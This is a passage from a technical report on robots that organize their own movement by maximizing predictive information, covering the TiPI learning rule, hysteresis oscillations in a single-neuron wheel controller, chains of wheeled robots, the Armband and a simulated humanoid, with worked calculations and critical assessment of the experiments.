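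When the world contained a latent oscillation, a rhythm it could sustain but that was too damped or too weak to dominate by itself, the controller instead learned to resonate with it. *Information-driven self-organization* describes this for a two-dimensional system built to imitate bodies with a latent rhythm of locomotion, and concludes that maximizing predictive information means to "recognize and amplify" such oscillations.

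A small calculation makes the effect plausible. Suppose the body alone rotates the readings by its own angle and keeps 90% of their length at each step, which gives 2.4 bits of predictive information. The controller then adds a contribution of 8% of their length, which it can apply at any angle. The table shows the result for three choices of that angle.

| Controller's push relative to the body's rhythm | Combined factor $r$ | One-step PI (bits) |
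|---|---|---|
| In phase | 0.98 | 4.7 |
| A quarter-cycle off | 0.90 | 2.4 |
| Opposed | 0.82 | 1.6 |

A push in phase with the body nearly doubles the PI, just as a well-timed push keeps a swing going, while a push a quarter-cycle off hardly helps. A rule that follows the slope of the PI therefore moves the controller toward the body's own frequency, even though the controller stores neither that frequency nor a description of the body. The word "recognize" describes this outcome, since the controller has no separate step for identifying a rhythm and then deciding to use it.

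This result goes beyond the two-wheeled robot because the form of the movement now comes from the body. If it carries over to legs and joints, it would explain how a rule with no description of walking or rolling could produce gait-like movement. The linear examples give this only limited support because they have no ground contact and no saturation. Martius and colleagues qualify the point with "at least in this simple example".

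### What the Gaussian and one-step assumptions leave out

The formula $I = \tfrac12\log_2(v/\sigma^2)$ is exact for Gaussian readings, but above the bifurcation the speeds cluster around two values, with few readings between them. For example, with $c = 2$, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, and a recording long enough to contain equal amounts of forward and backward motion, the overall variance is about 0.93 and the formula gives 3.3 bits. The true figure is about 1 bit, nearly all of it for direction. The formula gives too high a value because a Gaussian with the same variance would include many speeds in the gap between the clusters.

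Linearizing around the robot's current motion avoids this error but leaves out the bit that encodes direction. Martius and colleagues note that nonlinearity makes PI hard to evaluate even in a one-dimensional system with two stable states. For systems with many sensors, they also assume that the prediction errors are small and Gaussian. They suggest that the resulting formula can be treated either as an approximation to the PI or as a new objective that measures variability by variances and correlations instead of entropy. Under the second reading there is no approximation error, but the robot is no longer strictly maximizing information.

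The assumption is least accurate during collisions. When a wheel suddenly stops against a wall, the error is much larger than from ordinary slip, and the errors that follow are correlated for as long as the robot stays in contact. Collisions are also when the robot's response to its surroundings is most interesting.

The one-step assumption leaves out anything that depends on the robot's position. If the robot drives back and forth between two walls at a steady speed, the time since its last reversal predicts the next collision quite well, and an observer could work out that time from the history of wheel readings. But a single speed reading is the same in the middle of the arena as just before impact, so one-step PI doesn't measure this longer regularity. A memoryless controller couldn't use it anyway.

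The linear formula also holds only once the variance has settled. At $c = 0.99$ that takes hundreds of steps, but a robot that adjusts $c$ at every step changes its behavior long before then.

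## How can a robot maximize predictive information while its behavior keeps changing?

Estimating predictive information (PI) from a recording works only if the readings are stationary, meaning that their probabilities stay the same throughout. More data then improves the estimate. A robot that keeps changing its own connections doesn't produce stationary readings. They follow one distribution while it rocks on the spot and another while it rolls. Averaging over both doesn't accurately describe either behavior, and a longer recording only mixes in more behaviors.

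Martius and colleagues wanted behavior that keeps developing, so they couldn't wait for the statistics to settle. They replaced PI with time-local predictive information (TiPI), which is calculated over a short time window, given the reading at its start.

### Conditioning on the first reading

Suppose the window began $\tau$ steps ago, with the reading $s_{t-\tau}$. TiPI is the one-step PI between the last two readings, calculated with probabilities that all depend on that starting reading:

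$$I^{\tau} = I(S_t; S_{t-1} \mid S_{t-\tau} = s_{t-\tau}).$$

If we restarted the robot many times from the same reading, with the same connections but different noise each time, its readings after $\tau$ steps would form a distribution. TiPI is the entropy of this distribution minus the uncertainty that remains about the final reading once the reading one step earlier is also known.

TiPI uses only the starting reading that occurred. The usual conditional mutual information averages over all possible starting readings, so the robot would need to know how often it visits each one.

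Nobody can restart a real robot this way, so the robot uses its forward model instead of repetitions to calculate the cloud. It needs only the combined function $\psi$ from homeokinesis, which predicts the next reading from the current one, and the typical size of the prediction errors $\xi$.

### How prediction errors accumulate

Start with the first reading in the window and apply $\psi$ repeatedly, without correcting the prediction when new readings arrive. Let $\delta s_t$ be the difference between the actual reading and this uncorrected prediction. An error made in the first step passes through the sensorimotor loop, which amplifies or damps it, and the second step adds a new error:

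$$\delta s_t \approx L\,\delta s_{t-1} + \xi_t.$$

Here $L$ is the table of sensitivities (the Jacobian) introduced with homeokinesis. The approximation holds when the errors are small.

The deviations $\delta s$ have the same TiPI as the readings. This is because the uncorrected prediction is a fixed number once the starting reading is known, and subtracting a fixed number from the readings shifts their distribution without changing its spread.

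If the errors are also Gaussian, the TiPI in nats is

$$I^{\tau} = \tfrac12\ln|\Sigma| - \tfrac12\ln|D|.$$

$D$ is the covariance matrix of the one-step prediction errors. Its diagonal contains the variance of each sensor's error, and the other entries show which errors tend to occur together. $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the deviations that have accumulated by the end of the window. The vertical bars denote the determinant, whose square root is proportional to the volume of the cloud. TiPI is therefore the logarithm of the ratio of the cloud's volume after $\tau$ steps to its volume after one step.

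A window of one step gives $\Sigma = D$ and a TiPI of zero. The shortest useful window has two steps. If errors at different times are independent,

$$\Sigma = D + LDL^{\top},$$

which is the new noise plus the previous step's noise after one pass through the loop. With a single sensor whose errors have variance $\sigma^2$, this becomes $\sigma^2(1+L^2)$, so

$$I = \tfrac12\ln(1+L^2).$$

Longer windows add $L^4$, $L^6$ and so on inside the logarithm. In a stable linear loop, the infinite sum gives $-\tfrac12\ln(1-L^2)$, the stationary formula used for the two-wheeled robot. At $L = 0.9$, the two-step value is 0.30 nats and the stationary value is 0.83. The stationary formula is undefined when $L$ is 1 or more, but the two-step formula still works, so a robot can use it while passing through unstable motion.

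### The algorithm for a two-step window

In their robots, Martius and colleagues use the two-step window. The calculation at each time step runs as follows.

1. **Predict.** The controller turns the reading $s_{t-1}$ into motor commands, and the forward model predicts the next reading, $\psi(s_{t-1})$. The robot also calculates a two-step prediction from the reading before that, $\psi(\psi(s_{t-2}))$.
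2. **Measure the error.** When $s_t$ arrives, the robot subtracts each prediction from it. The first subtraction gives the ordinary error $\xi_t$ and the second gives the deviation $\delta s_t$. The earlier deviation, $\delta s_{t-1} = s_{t-1} - \psi(s_{t-2})$, is already available.
3. **Update the forward model.** The changes are $\Delta V = \eta\,\xi a^{\top}$, $\Delta T = \eta\,\xi s^{\top}$ and $\Delta b = \eta\,\xi$, where $\eta$ is a learning rate. The robot also moves its running estimate of $\Sigma$ slightly toward $\delta s_t\,\delta s_t^{\top}$.
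4. **Update the controller.** With a second learning rate $\varepsilon$, the connection from sensor $j$ to neuron $i$ and the neuron's offset change by

$$\Delta C_{ij} = \varepsilon(\delta\mu_i\,\delta s_j - \gamma_i a_i s_j), \qquad \Delta h_i = -\varepsilon\gamma_i a_i.$$

In the last step, $\delta s_j$ is the earlier deviation at sensor $j$, and $\delta\mu_i$ is the later deviation, translated from the sensors back to neuron $i$. The robot computes $\delta\mu_i$ by multiplying $\delta s_t$ by the inverse of $\Sigma$ and passing the result backward through the forward model. The factor $\gamma_i$ equals $2(C\,\delta s_{t-1})_i\,\delta\mu_i$ and is usually positive.

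The Hebbian term, $\delta\mu_i\,\delta s_j$, strengthens a connection when a sensor deviation is followed by a deviation in the direction that the neuron's response would produce. The loop then amplifies similar disturbances more strongly.

The second term is anti-Hebbian. It weakens a connection when the neuron's input and output are both large and have the same sign, which counteracts saturation.

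Martius and colleagues call the rule "essentially local", in the sense described earlier for linear systems. With several sensors, the rule is only partly local, because calculating $\delta\mu_i$ requires the forward model and $\Sigma$, which combine information from the whole body.

### One neuron

With one neuron and one sensor, everything can be worked out by hand. As before, the neuron's output is $a = \tanh(cs+h)$, the next reading is this output plus noise, and the sensitivity is $L = c(1-a^2)$. For a fixed current reading $s$, the slopes are

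$$\frac{dI}{dL} = \frac{L}{1+L^2}, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial c} = \frac{L}{c}(1-2cas), \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial h} = -2aL.$$

Multiplying the first slope by each of the others gives the two updates:

$$\Delta c = \varepsilon\gamma\left(\frac{1}{2c} - as\right), \qquad \Delta h = -\varepsilon\gamma a, \qquad \gamma = \frac{2L^2}{1+L^2}.$$

These updates can't both stop changing the parameters while the loop has any sensitivity. The offset $h$ stops changing only when the output $a$ is zero, but the feedback strength $c$ stops changing only when $2cas = 1$, which is impossible when $a = 0$. The equations therefore have no final state, even with a low learning rate.

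If $c$ starts out negative and the wheel is near rest, the rule makes $c$ more negative, as with ordinary PI. The motor then receives commands opposite to its current motion. Der's *On the Role of Embodiment for Self-Organizing Robots* calls this the "regime of self-destruction" because such commands might eventually ruin the motor. TiPI does not penalize such commands.

### The hysteresis oscillation

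The noise strength doesn't appear in the one-neuron updates, so we can set it to zero and follow the behavior step by step. A wheel with $c$ fixed at 1.2 and $h$ starting at zero has two steady speeds, 0.66 of its maximum forward and 0.66 backward.

Suppose it is driving forward. The sensitivity is 0.68, which makes $\gamma$ about 0.63. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the offset falls by $0.1 \times 0.63 \times 0.66 \approx 0.042$. The next speed is $\tanh(1.2 \times 0.66 - 0.042) \approx 0.63$, a little slower. Repeating the calculation gives these values:

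| Step | Speed | Sensitivity $L$ | TiPI (nats) | Offset $h$ after update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.19 | −0.04 |
| 3 | 0.59 | 0.78 | 0.24 | −0.13 |
| 5 | 0.42 | 0.99 | 0.34 | −0.22 |
| 7 | 0.09 | 1.19 | 0.44 | −0.26 |
| 8 | −0.15 | 1.17 | 0.43 | −0.24 |
| 9 | −0.40 | 1.01 | 0.35 | −0.20 |
| 10 | −0.59 | 0.78 | 0.24 | −0.16 |
| 12 | −0.74 | 0.54 | 0.13 | −0.08 |

Once the offset $h$ falls below about −0.056, the steady forward speed no longer exists. This happens at the second step, but the wheel takes six more steps to slow down and reverse, and $h$ keeps falling during that time. When the wheel starts moving backward, the sign of the update changes and $h$ begins to rise. The wheel moves forward again at step 23.

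Martius and colleagues picture the wheel's state as a ball in a landscape with two valleys, one for each direction. Changing $h$ makes the occupied valley shallower until it disappears and the ball rolls into the other, where the process starts again. The backward state disappears only when $h$ rises above +0.056. Between the two thresholds, the wheel can turn in either direction depending on its history, which is known as hysteresis. The researchers call the cycle a "self-induced hysteresis oscillation". The oscillation also occurs when the rule controls $c$, which rises and then fluctuates around 1.2.

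If the rule stopped changing $h$ in the middle of a cycle, the wheel would keep driving in one direction. A joint would hold its position under a constant motor command, because the command specifies an angle, so the changing offset can keep the joint moving. The Armband applies the one-neuron rule separately to each of its joints, which helps explain why it stops when the rule is switched off. *The Sensorimotor Loop as a Dynamical System* describes a similar dependence in simulated robots controlled by a single neuron with a changing threshold. For some parameter settings, holding either the threshold or the movement fixed makes the motion disappear.

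### Does the rule maximize predictive information?

In the calculation above, TiPI is highest when the wheel has almost stopped, because the neuron is most sensitive near zero output. Averaged over a full cycle, TiPI is about 0.25 nats, compared with 0.19 nats for steady driving at $h = 0$ and about 0.35 nats for a wheel at rest with $c$ just below 1. Staying at rest would therefore give a higher average TiPI than oscillating. The robot oscillates anyway because the rule only follows the slope from its current state, which pushes $c$ past 1.

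The oscillation doesn't maximize long-run PI either. For a noisy wheel that can turn in two directions, PI measured over a recording with many reversals is highest when both directions are equally stable, at $h = 0$. A rule based on such a recording would settle there, but the TiPI rule passes through $h = 0$ and continues. Martius and colleagues defend the short window on practical grounds, because the average time before noise reverses the motion grows exponentially with the depth of the valley and can exceed the time scale of the behavior by orders of magnitude.

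For robots with more sensors, the implemented rule makes further approximations, such as omitting the noise term, $\tfrac12\ln|D|$, from the slope. Martius and colleagues assume that the errors are essentially noise that the controller's connections don't affect. They justify this by noting that the controller is simple and that the behavior it produces in their experiments is typically easy to predict.

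This omission matters because the noise term in the formula penalizes unpredictability. Suppose $L = 1$ and the robot hits an obstacle, making the variance of the latest error four times that of the previous one. The TiPI falls from 0.35 to 0.11 nats. If a change in the connections made such collisions more common, the controller's update would not account for the resulting drop in TiPI.

The rule also replaces the average of $\delta s\,\delta s^{\top}$ with the value from a single step. In standard stochastic gradient methods, the resulting inaccuracies average out if the learning rate is small and shrinks toward zero. Here the learning rate doesn't shrink and is often large. A single update can also go in the wrong direction. For example, with $L = 0.5$ and successive errors of 0.1 and −0.1, the deviations are 0.1 and −0.05. Their product is negative, so the Hebbian term weakens a connection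 that it would strengthen on average.

Martius and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the rule "just a rough approximation of the original TiPI", but they accept it because they want the robot's recent readings to drive exploration directly. They think single readings help with this, and that large learning rates let the changes in the connections interact with the movement. Der had described homeokinesis similarly in 2008, with connections changing about as fast as the behavior.

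The process also usually fails to converge, which they regard as desirable. Increasing TiPI weakens the robot's current attractor, a state or repeating movement to which it returns after small disturbances. The attractor may eventually disappear, and as it weakens, the adjustments that would raise TiPI change. They call the controller's process "exploration dynamics" rather than "learning" because "nothing is learnt" in the sense of reaching a final behavior. The forward model does learn, if only briefly, and the controller's connections also come to reflect the robot's surroundings, as Martius and colleagues found in their humanoid.

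An earlier method comes closer to maximization in the ordinary sense. Zahedi, Ay and Der (2009), in *Higher coordination with less control*, divide sensor readings and actions into discrete values and store their probabilities in tables, which the robot uses to calculate the slope of one-step PI. The learning rate is $1/(n+1)$ after $n$ steps, which satisfies a standard condition for convergence, and the calculated PI approaches the true value if the process is stationary. But as they point out, this rate causes large changes early on and may approach zero too quickly. A robot that learns this way gradually loses its ability to change, unlike the TiPI robot.

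### Exploration without random actions

Many learning systems explore by adding random variation to their actions and reducing it as they improve. This becomes inefficient when a body has many joints. Even with only three positions per joint, a body with 17 joints would have about 129 million possible postures, and most random sequences of them would not form a coordinated movement.

In the TiPI rule, every change to the controller is a fixed function of recent readings and the robot's current parameters. Martius and colleagues call this a self-directed search. They argue that the search is automatically confined to movements that matter physically, because the readings reflect gravity, contact and the connections between limbs. The wheel example above shows that such a rule can produce repeated changes of direction without noise.

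They also argue that random actions make a robot less autonomous, because a random number generator is foreign to its own dynamics. Determinism alone can't support this distinction, because a computer's pseudo-random number generator is also deterministic and its state could be counted as part of the robot. The TiPI rule differs from such a generator because the variation it produces depends on what the body has just done.

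This dependence can also restrict exploration. Martius and colleagues found enough variety in active, many-jointed robots, but warn that exploration may be too limited when the behavior is stabilizing. In the extreme case, a noise-free wheel whose speed and offset are exactly zero never moves. The rule therefore needs some noise, as homeokinesis does, though the noise can be arbitrarily weak.

### How the rule compares with homeokinesis

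*From Fixed-Point Flows to Hysteresis Oscillators* (Der and Martius, 2011) had already studied the one-dimensional case of homeokinesis. Minimizing the time-loop error gives the same updates for $c$ and $h$ as the TiPI rule, except that $4\xi^2/L^2$ replaces $\gamma$.

This factor affects only the speed of change, but it can differ greatly between the two rules. For a prediction error of 0.1 and a sensitivity of 0.1, the factor is 4 in homeokinesis and about 0.02 in the TiPI rule. At a sensitivity of 1, it is 0.04 in homeokinesis and 1 in the TiPI rule. Homeokinesis therefore changes an insensitive loop quickly, while the TiPI rule may leave a saturated neuron almost unchanged for a long time.

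With several sensors, both rules still combine a term that amplifies disturbances with one that counteracts saturation. The homeokinetic updates given by Martius, Der and Herrmann contain the inverse of $L$ or a pseudoinverse, while the TiPI rule uses the inverse of $\Sigma = D + LDL^{\top}$. Because $\Sigma$ includes $D$, it remains invertible even where $L$ is zero, as long as there is some noise in every direction.

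The TiPI rule still needs this inverse, but the robot can calculate $\Sigma^{-1}$ once at the start and then adjust it after each reading. With $n$ sensors, each adjustment takes on the order of $n^2$ operations, compared with $n^3$ for a new inversion.

Zahedi, Ay and Der go further and describe the 2008 PI rule for the two-wheeled robot as equivalent to homeokinesis under certain constraints. These include that the forward model is a deterministic function plus Gaussian noise. The one-sensor formulas support this equivalence, except in the speed of learning.

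But with several sensors, the principles can differ even when the model is deterministic with Gaussian noise. In the earlier example of two independent readings, PI maximization mainly reinforced the more sensitive one and homeokinesis the less sensitive one. The two-step TiPI also favors the more sensitive reading, though its slope there is only about five times steeper. This difference changes only how fast each neuron learns if each reading has its own neuron, but if the readings share connections, the two principles can change those connections in opposite directions.

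Since the Armband uses the one-neuron updates, its rolling can't show whether predictive information or homeokinesis is the better explanation.

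## What coordinated behavior appears in robots with many moving parts?

Most robots can travel only if several motors act together, but none of the learning rules described so far explicitly requires this. In some of the robots below, each motor has its own controller, which receives no signal from the others. These motors can coordinate only through the body. When one motor pushes, the wheels or joints attached to it also move, and their sensors register the movement.

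The experiments date from 2008 to 2014, and almost all are simulations. They come from a small group of researchers associated with the Max Planck Institute for Mathematics in the Sciences in Leipzig.

### Robot chains without communication

In *Higher coordination with less control*, Zahedi and colleagues simulated two-wheeled robots, each 10 cm across, alone and in chains of three or five. Hinges let neighboring robots swing about 50 degrees to either side. The robots drove in an empty 8 m by 8 m arena. Each wheel had only a speed sensor, so no robot could directly detect the walls or its neighbors.

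The researchers compared two ways of dividing control. In per-robot control, each robot had one controller that read both wheel speeds and commanded both wheels. In per-wheel control, each wheel had its own controller, so a chain of five robots had ten. The controllers never exchanged signals.

These controllers were tables of probabilities rather than neurons. Zahedi and colleagues divided the speed range into four equal bins: fast backward, slow backward, slow forward and fast forward. For each measured bin, a per-wheel table held the probability of commanding each of the four speeds, so it had 16 entries. A per-robot table covered every combination of two wheel speeds, so it had 256. All entries started equal, so the first commands were random. The previous section's learning rule for tables then adjusted the entries ten times a second for a million updates, or nearly 28 hours of simulated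 time.

Zahedi and colleagues tried between 3 and 30 bins and found less coordination with more than eight than with four.

### Predictive information and coverage

Predictive information (PI) rose in all six configurations. The table gives the final values in bits. The controllers' own values are hard to compare, because a per-wheel controller calculates the PI of one speed and a per-robot controller the PI of two. For the last column, Zahedi and colleagues therefore calculated PI the same way for every robot. They took the last 500,000 recorded readings of both wheels, sorted each speed into 30 bins and calculated one-step PI. The highest possible value in that column is $\log_2 900 \approx 9.81$ bits.

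| Robots | One controller per | PI calculated by the controller | Highest possible for the controller | PI per robot from recordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | robot | 1.66 | 4 | 2.60 |
| 3 | robot | 0.90 | 4 | 1.59 |
| 5 | robot | 0.89 | 4 | 1.70 |
| 1 | wheel | 1.80 | 2 | 4.01 |
| 3 | wheel | 0.80 | 2 | 2.25 |
| 5 | wheel | 0.84 | 2 | 2.39 |

Measured PI was higher with per-wheel control than with per-robot control at every chain length. The smaller differences in the last column may not be meaningful. The 900 possible pairs of wheel speeds allow 810,000 possible transitions, more than the number of readings, and PI calculated from such sparse counts tends to be too high. If 100,000 different transitions occurred, the excess would be about 0.14 bits, as large as the gap between three and five robots with per-wheel control. The published table also gives only one value for each configuration,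 with no spread over repeated runs.

PI says nothing about where a robot goes, so Zahedi and colleagues measured that separately with coverage entropy. They divided the arena into 400 square patches and counted how often the center robot was in each one. If $p_k$ is the fraction of time spent in patch $k$, the coverage entropy is

$$H_{\text{cov}} = -\sum_{k=1}^{400} p_k\log_2 p_k.$$

It is zero if the robot never leaves one patch and reaches its maximum of about 8.64 bits if the robot spends equal time in every patch.

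Over a whole run, coverage entropy mainly reflects how fast a robot spreads out, since even an aimless robot gets everywhere eventually. All six configurations ended up covering the entire arena. Zahedi and colleagues therefore also calculated coverage entropy in a sliding window of 1,000 updates. A robot that drives straight through 16 patches in that time, a distance of 6.4 m, scores 4 bits, while one that moves around within a single patch scores zero.

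The length of the trail that a chain of robots leaves is an indirect measure of their coordination. A chain makes progress only if most of its robots push in the same direction, so long trails imply that the robots are pushing together. A lone robot's trail can't indicate coordination between robots.

All three configurations with per-wheel control did better than the three with per-robot control. Among the per-wheel configurations, five robots were the fastest to explore well, followed by three robots. A single robot took much longer but eventually explored about as well.

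This is counterintuitive, as Zahedi and colleagues note, because a controller for one wheel has less information and fewer possible responses than one for a whole robot. In a longer chain, more neighbors also disturb the wheel it controls.

The comparison also shows that PI can't be used to rank different bodies by how well they explore or coordinate. The lone robot with per-wheel control had 4.01 bits of PI, while the five-robot chain that explored fastest had 2.39 bits per robot. The lone robot with per-robot control had 2.60 bits, also more than the robots in that chain, but it explored less well. Zahedi and colleagues warn that one can't conclude from a rise in PI alone how a robot's behavior has changed.

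When the body stays the same, PI is a better guide. In the robot chains, the type of control with more PI also had better coverage at every length. Martius and colleagues cite a similar finding from a 2008 experiment, in which the PI of a single wheel sensor was highest when the robots cooperated well enough for the whole chain to move around. They also report, without giving measurements, that chains cooperate and explore better with the rule for time-local predictive information (TiPI), because the changing offsets help them get out of dead ends.

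### How a chain keeps its direction

The single robot with per-wheel control came closest to the maximum, with 1.80 of 2 possible bits, and Zahedi and colleagues worked out how. When a wheel was in the fast backward bin, its controller commanded some other speed. Any other speed had the same effect, because in a tenth of a second the wheel could only slow to the slow backward bin. From there, the controller commanded fast backward again with probability 0.95, so the wheel alternated between the two bins while the robot drove steadily backward. In the remaining 5% of cases, the wheel changed direction. Forward driving worked the same way.

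This is nearly the alternating stream from the beginning of the report, with a direction added. If the four bins are equally common, the readings have 2 bits of variety. After a fast reading, the next reading is certain. After a slow one, the uncertainty is 0.29 bits, the same as for a coin that lands heads 19 times in 20. The average uncertainty is about 0.14 bits, so the PI is about 1.86 bits, close to the measured value.

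About half of that PI comes from the alternation between fast and slow, which does not help the robot explore. A slow reading occurs every 0.2 seconds, so each wheel makes the reversals that matter for exploration about once every four seconds on average, and one wheel or the other reverses about every two seconds. If only one wheel reverses, the robot turns on the spot.

In a chain, a wheel's speed also depends on what the other controllers do. Zahedi and colleagues examined the chain of three robots with six controllers. When a wheel was moving fast in one direction, its controller was only slightly more likely to command the same direction (probability about 0.6) than the opposite one (about 0.4). But if one controller commands a reversal while the others don't, the chain drags that controller's wheel in the old direction. The wheel's sensor still gives the old reading, so at the next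 step the controller is again more likely to command the old direction.

The wheel sensor measures only one speed, but that speed indirectly reflects the movement of the whole chain. The controllers don't need signals from other robots because the hinges and the ground transmit the effects of each robot's commands.

To reverse the chain, at least two of the three robots have to change direction, which means four controllers. Zahedi and colleagues put the probability of this at roughly

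$$0.4^4 \approx 0.026,$$

or 2.6% per step. They use the same reasoning to explain why five robots with similar tables leave even longer trails.

The estimate is too simple to take literally because it gives the probability that four particular controllers command a reversal, and there are 15 ways to pick four out of six. If the controllers choose independently, at least four of the six command a reversal in about 18% of steps. In a chain of five, at least six of the ten do so in about 17% of steps, so the number of controllers alone doesn't explain the longer trails. Inertia probably accounts for the rest. If a moving chain takes several steps to turn around, the majority for reversal has to last that long, which becomes less likely as the number of controllers grows.

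The chains cover more ground than the lone robot but have lower predictive information, because the coupling that steadies them also makes each wheel's speed harder to predict. In the lone robot, a wheel's next speed depends almost entirely on its own controller, but in a chain it depends on random choices by several controllers, so the wheel's current speed predicts the next one less well.

The first minutes of each run provide a partial baseline for how much learning contributed, because the initial tables produced random commands. Zahedi and colleagues plot these minutes alongside the last 100 minutes. A stricter comparison, which they don't report, would use a chain that never learns but has a fixed 60% preference for its current direction. If that chain left equally long trails, the coupling and a little persistence would explain the coordination, and PI would matter only as one way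 to produce the persistence.

### Why the larger controller did worse

A single controller for both wheels can do everything two separate controllers can, because it can set each wheel's command from that wheel's speed alone. Its best possible PI is therefore at least as high, but in the lone robot it reached only 1.66 of 4 bits.

Either the learning rate had fallen too fast, freezing the table before it was finished, or learning had got stuck at an inferior solution. Zahedi and colleagues tried several other learning rates, including a constant one and one with a lower limit, but none removed the problem.

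They then built a good solution by hand. They took the two tables that the per-wheel controllers had learned and multiplied their entries to make one table for both wheels:

$$\alpha(a_{\text{left}},a_{\text{right}} \mid s_{\text{left}},s_{\text{right}}) = \alpha_{\text{left}}(a_{\text{left}} \mid s_{\text{left}})\;\alpha_{\text{right}}(a_{\text{right}} \mid s_{\text{right}}).$$

Here $\alpha(a \mid s)$ is the probability of command $a$ after reading $s$. The per-robot controller also received the learned frequencies of the readings and the learned model of the wheels. Starting from this table, it had twice the PI of a single per-wheel controller and explored just as well as the two together. After another million updates, the table had moved a total distance of only $1.9\times10^{-6}$.

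The larger controller could therefore represent the better solution, but the rule had not found it from a random start. Zahedi and colleagues conclude that the solution is optimal for the larger controller too. The tiny movement is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because their rule changes each probability in proportion to its present value, so a command with a probability near zero stays near zero even if it would be useful. The better argument is that the predictive information was already close to its maximum of 4 bits and could increase only slightly.

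Zahedi and colleagues explain the failure geometrically, treating every possible table as a point in a space. Each row of a table has to add up to 1, so a per-robot table has 240 numbers that can vary freely, while a pair of per-wheel tables has 24. The pairs therefore form a thin surface inside the larger space. Learning climbs toward higher PI, and Zahedi and colleagues suppose that the larger space contains a huge number of minor peaks where the climb can end, most of them off the surface. Restricting the controller to the surface would then remove most of these poor endpoints while keeping the good ones.

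They say they have not verified this picture analytically. It fits the hand-built table, but so would a simpler explanation, that the per-robot controller has too little data early on. The rule relies on a learned model of what follows each combination of reading and command. A per-wheel controller has 16 such combinations and a per-robot controller has 256. The first minute has 600 updates, which gives the smaller controller about 38 observations per combination and the larger one about two. The early updates are also the largest, so the per-robot controller changes most when its model has learned almost nothing about the wheels. The tests of other learning rates are some evidence against this explanation but don't rule it out.

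The rule also makes an approximation that affects both kinds of controller. When it calculates the slope of the PI, it ignores the fact that changing a table changes how often each reading occurs. It may therefore climb in a slightly wrong direction and stop at a point that is not a true peak.

The hand-built table tests only the lone robot. Nobody transferred the chains' per-wheel solutions to per-robot controllers, so it is unknown whether the same problem explains their poorer coverage.

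### The Armband

The Armband is a harder test of coordination than a chain of wheeled robots because, unlike the chain, it can't travel with fixed controllers. Eighteen separately controlled joints, 12 hinges and 6 sliding joints, connect its six rigid segments.

Martius and colleagues first held the offsets at zero and the feedback strength constant. No strength produced substantial locomotion. They then let the rule change the parameters and varied the update rate $\varepsilon$, running the robot ten times at each rate for ten simulated minutes on an empty plane. The robot stayed roughly in place below a threshold rate and traveled at a wide range of rates above it. One of their recordings uses a rate of 0.5, and they give a rate of 0.005 for the accompanying video.

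Weak motors are important to the design because they rule out a trivial explanation for the rolling. With strong motors, a command of zero pulls every joint to its middle position and makes the ring nearly round, and a round ring rolls at the slightest push without any coordination.

A sagging ring must bend and straighten its joints one after another to roll. None of the 18 neurons contains this sequence. It presumably arises because gravity and the ground bend each joint differently depending on where it is in the ring. Each neuron amplifies the bend it measures until its changing offset reverses the command, and by then the movement has brought another joint into the same position. Martius and colleagues call this spontaneous cooperation among the controllers, but they don't report how the timing of one joint depends on its neighbors, which would be the most direct evidence of cooperation.

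In a 40-second recording, the robot rolls back and forth between two walls in a very regular cycle, crossing an obstacle on the way. Martius and colleagues observed reversals mainly when the motors were weak, which supports their view that the robot doesn't simply bounce off. They don't report how many collisions end in a reversal.

The Armband's halt whenever the updates stop and the runs at constant feedback strength are good evidence that the robot needs changing commands to travel. They are not yet evidence that the commands have to follow the slope of predictive information. As the wheel example showed, the rule makes even a single neuron oscillate without any noise. Martius and colleagues did not test two other kinds of commands that might also move the ring: a separate slow rhythm for each of the eighteen joints, unconnected to any sensor, and random commands that change at a suitable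 speed.

The paper compares the Armband with a version whose controllers other researchers had evolved. Evolution needed a more complicated neural network and took much longer, whereas the TiPI rule produced rolling almost immediately. The robot also switched to jumping several times. But the comparison includes no figures for speed or reliability, and the evolved robot had to move in a particular direction, while the TiPI robot could move in either.

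### A humanoid in four environments

Martius and colleagues also gave a simulated humanoid with 17 joints a single controller that connects every joint sensor to every motor, unlike the separate wheel and joint controllers above. It has 289 connection strengths and 17 offsets. The sensors measure only joint angles, so the controller gets no direct information about whether the robot is upright or what it is touching.

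The humanoid lay on flat ground, hung from a bungee-like spring, held on to a high bar with its hands, or was stuck in a narrow pit. Each of these four situations had three 40-minute runs, with the robot starting upright, tilted forward 0.5 degrees, or tilted forward 5 degrees. All 12 runs began with the same connection strengths, which came from a preparatory run on the bungee. The simulation contained no noise, so runs in the same environment differed only because of the starting tilt.

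Martius and colleagues compared the table of connection strengths $C$ across runs at every second and averaged the differences over time. They ignored the signs of the connections because reversing them often leaves the behavior qualitatively the same. They then applied hierarchical clustering, which joins the two most similar items first and continues until everything is in one tree.

Grouping the runs by connection strengths put the three runs from each environment together. There are 15,400 ways to sort 12 runs into four groups of three, so this is very unlikely to be an accident. The pit runs differed most from the rest, followed by the high bar runs. The ground and bungee runs were less distinct, although their movements look quite different in the videos, so these differences are only a rough measure of differences in behavior.

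Martius and colleagues found that the environment influences the connections more than a small tilt at the start does, and they say that the controller has "internalized" the physical conditions. The result wasn't guaranteed, because in a deterministic system with strong amplification, a tilt of half a degree could have sent the runs in entirely different directions. But almost any rule that changes connections according to sensor readings would leave traces of the environment in them. They didn't compare TiPI with another learning rule, which would show whether TiPI leaves clearer traces. They also didn't test whether the traces are useful, for example by moving a controller adapted to the pit into a new pit and checking whether it did better there.

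### Few dimensions at a time, many over a run

Martius and colleagues expected the humanoid's joints to move in coordination for short periods, as they do in steady walking, and its movements to vary more over a whole run.

Martius and colleagues tested this with principal component analysis, which finds the combinations of joint angles that account for most of the variation in a recording. One component is enough if all the joints swing together in one rhythm, but two are needed if the legs lag behind the arms by a quarter-cycle. They cut a 40-minute bungee recording into chunks and counted the components required for 95% of the variance in each chunk. They had little success with other ways of measuring dimension because the patterns came and went too quickly.

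Short chunks needed few components and longer chunks needed more, as would be expected if the robot moved through a sequence of simple patterns. For example, if the robot goes through five rhythms that each need two components, a chunk that contains only one rhythm has a dimension of 2, while the whole recording may have a dimension of up to 10. This fits the videos, in which, according to Martius and colleagues, the humanoid repeats one pattern several times before another replaces it.

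A separate calculation compared the leading six components of ten-second chunks. The components overlapped strongly between chunks close together in time and usually less between chunks further apart, though some patterns came back later in the run.

The dimension analysis has better baselines than any of the other experiments here. The first was a random signal, which had the highest dimension, as expected. The second was the humanoid's movement when this signal drove its motors, which had a lower dimension because a heavy body can't follow rapid changes in the commands. The third was a controller whose connections stayed fixed because its update rate was zero. The TiPI rule produced more complex behavior than this controller, so the continuing changes in the connections add variety beyond what the body and a fixed controller produce.

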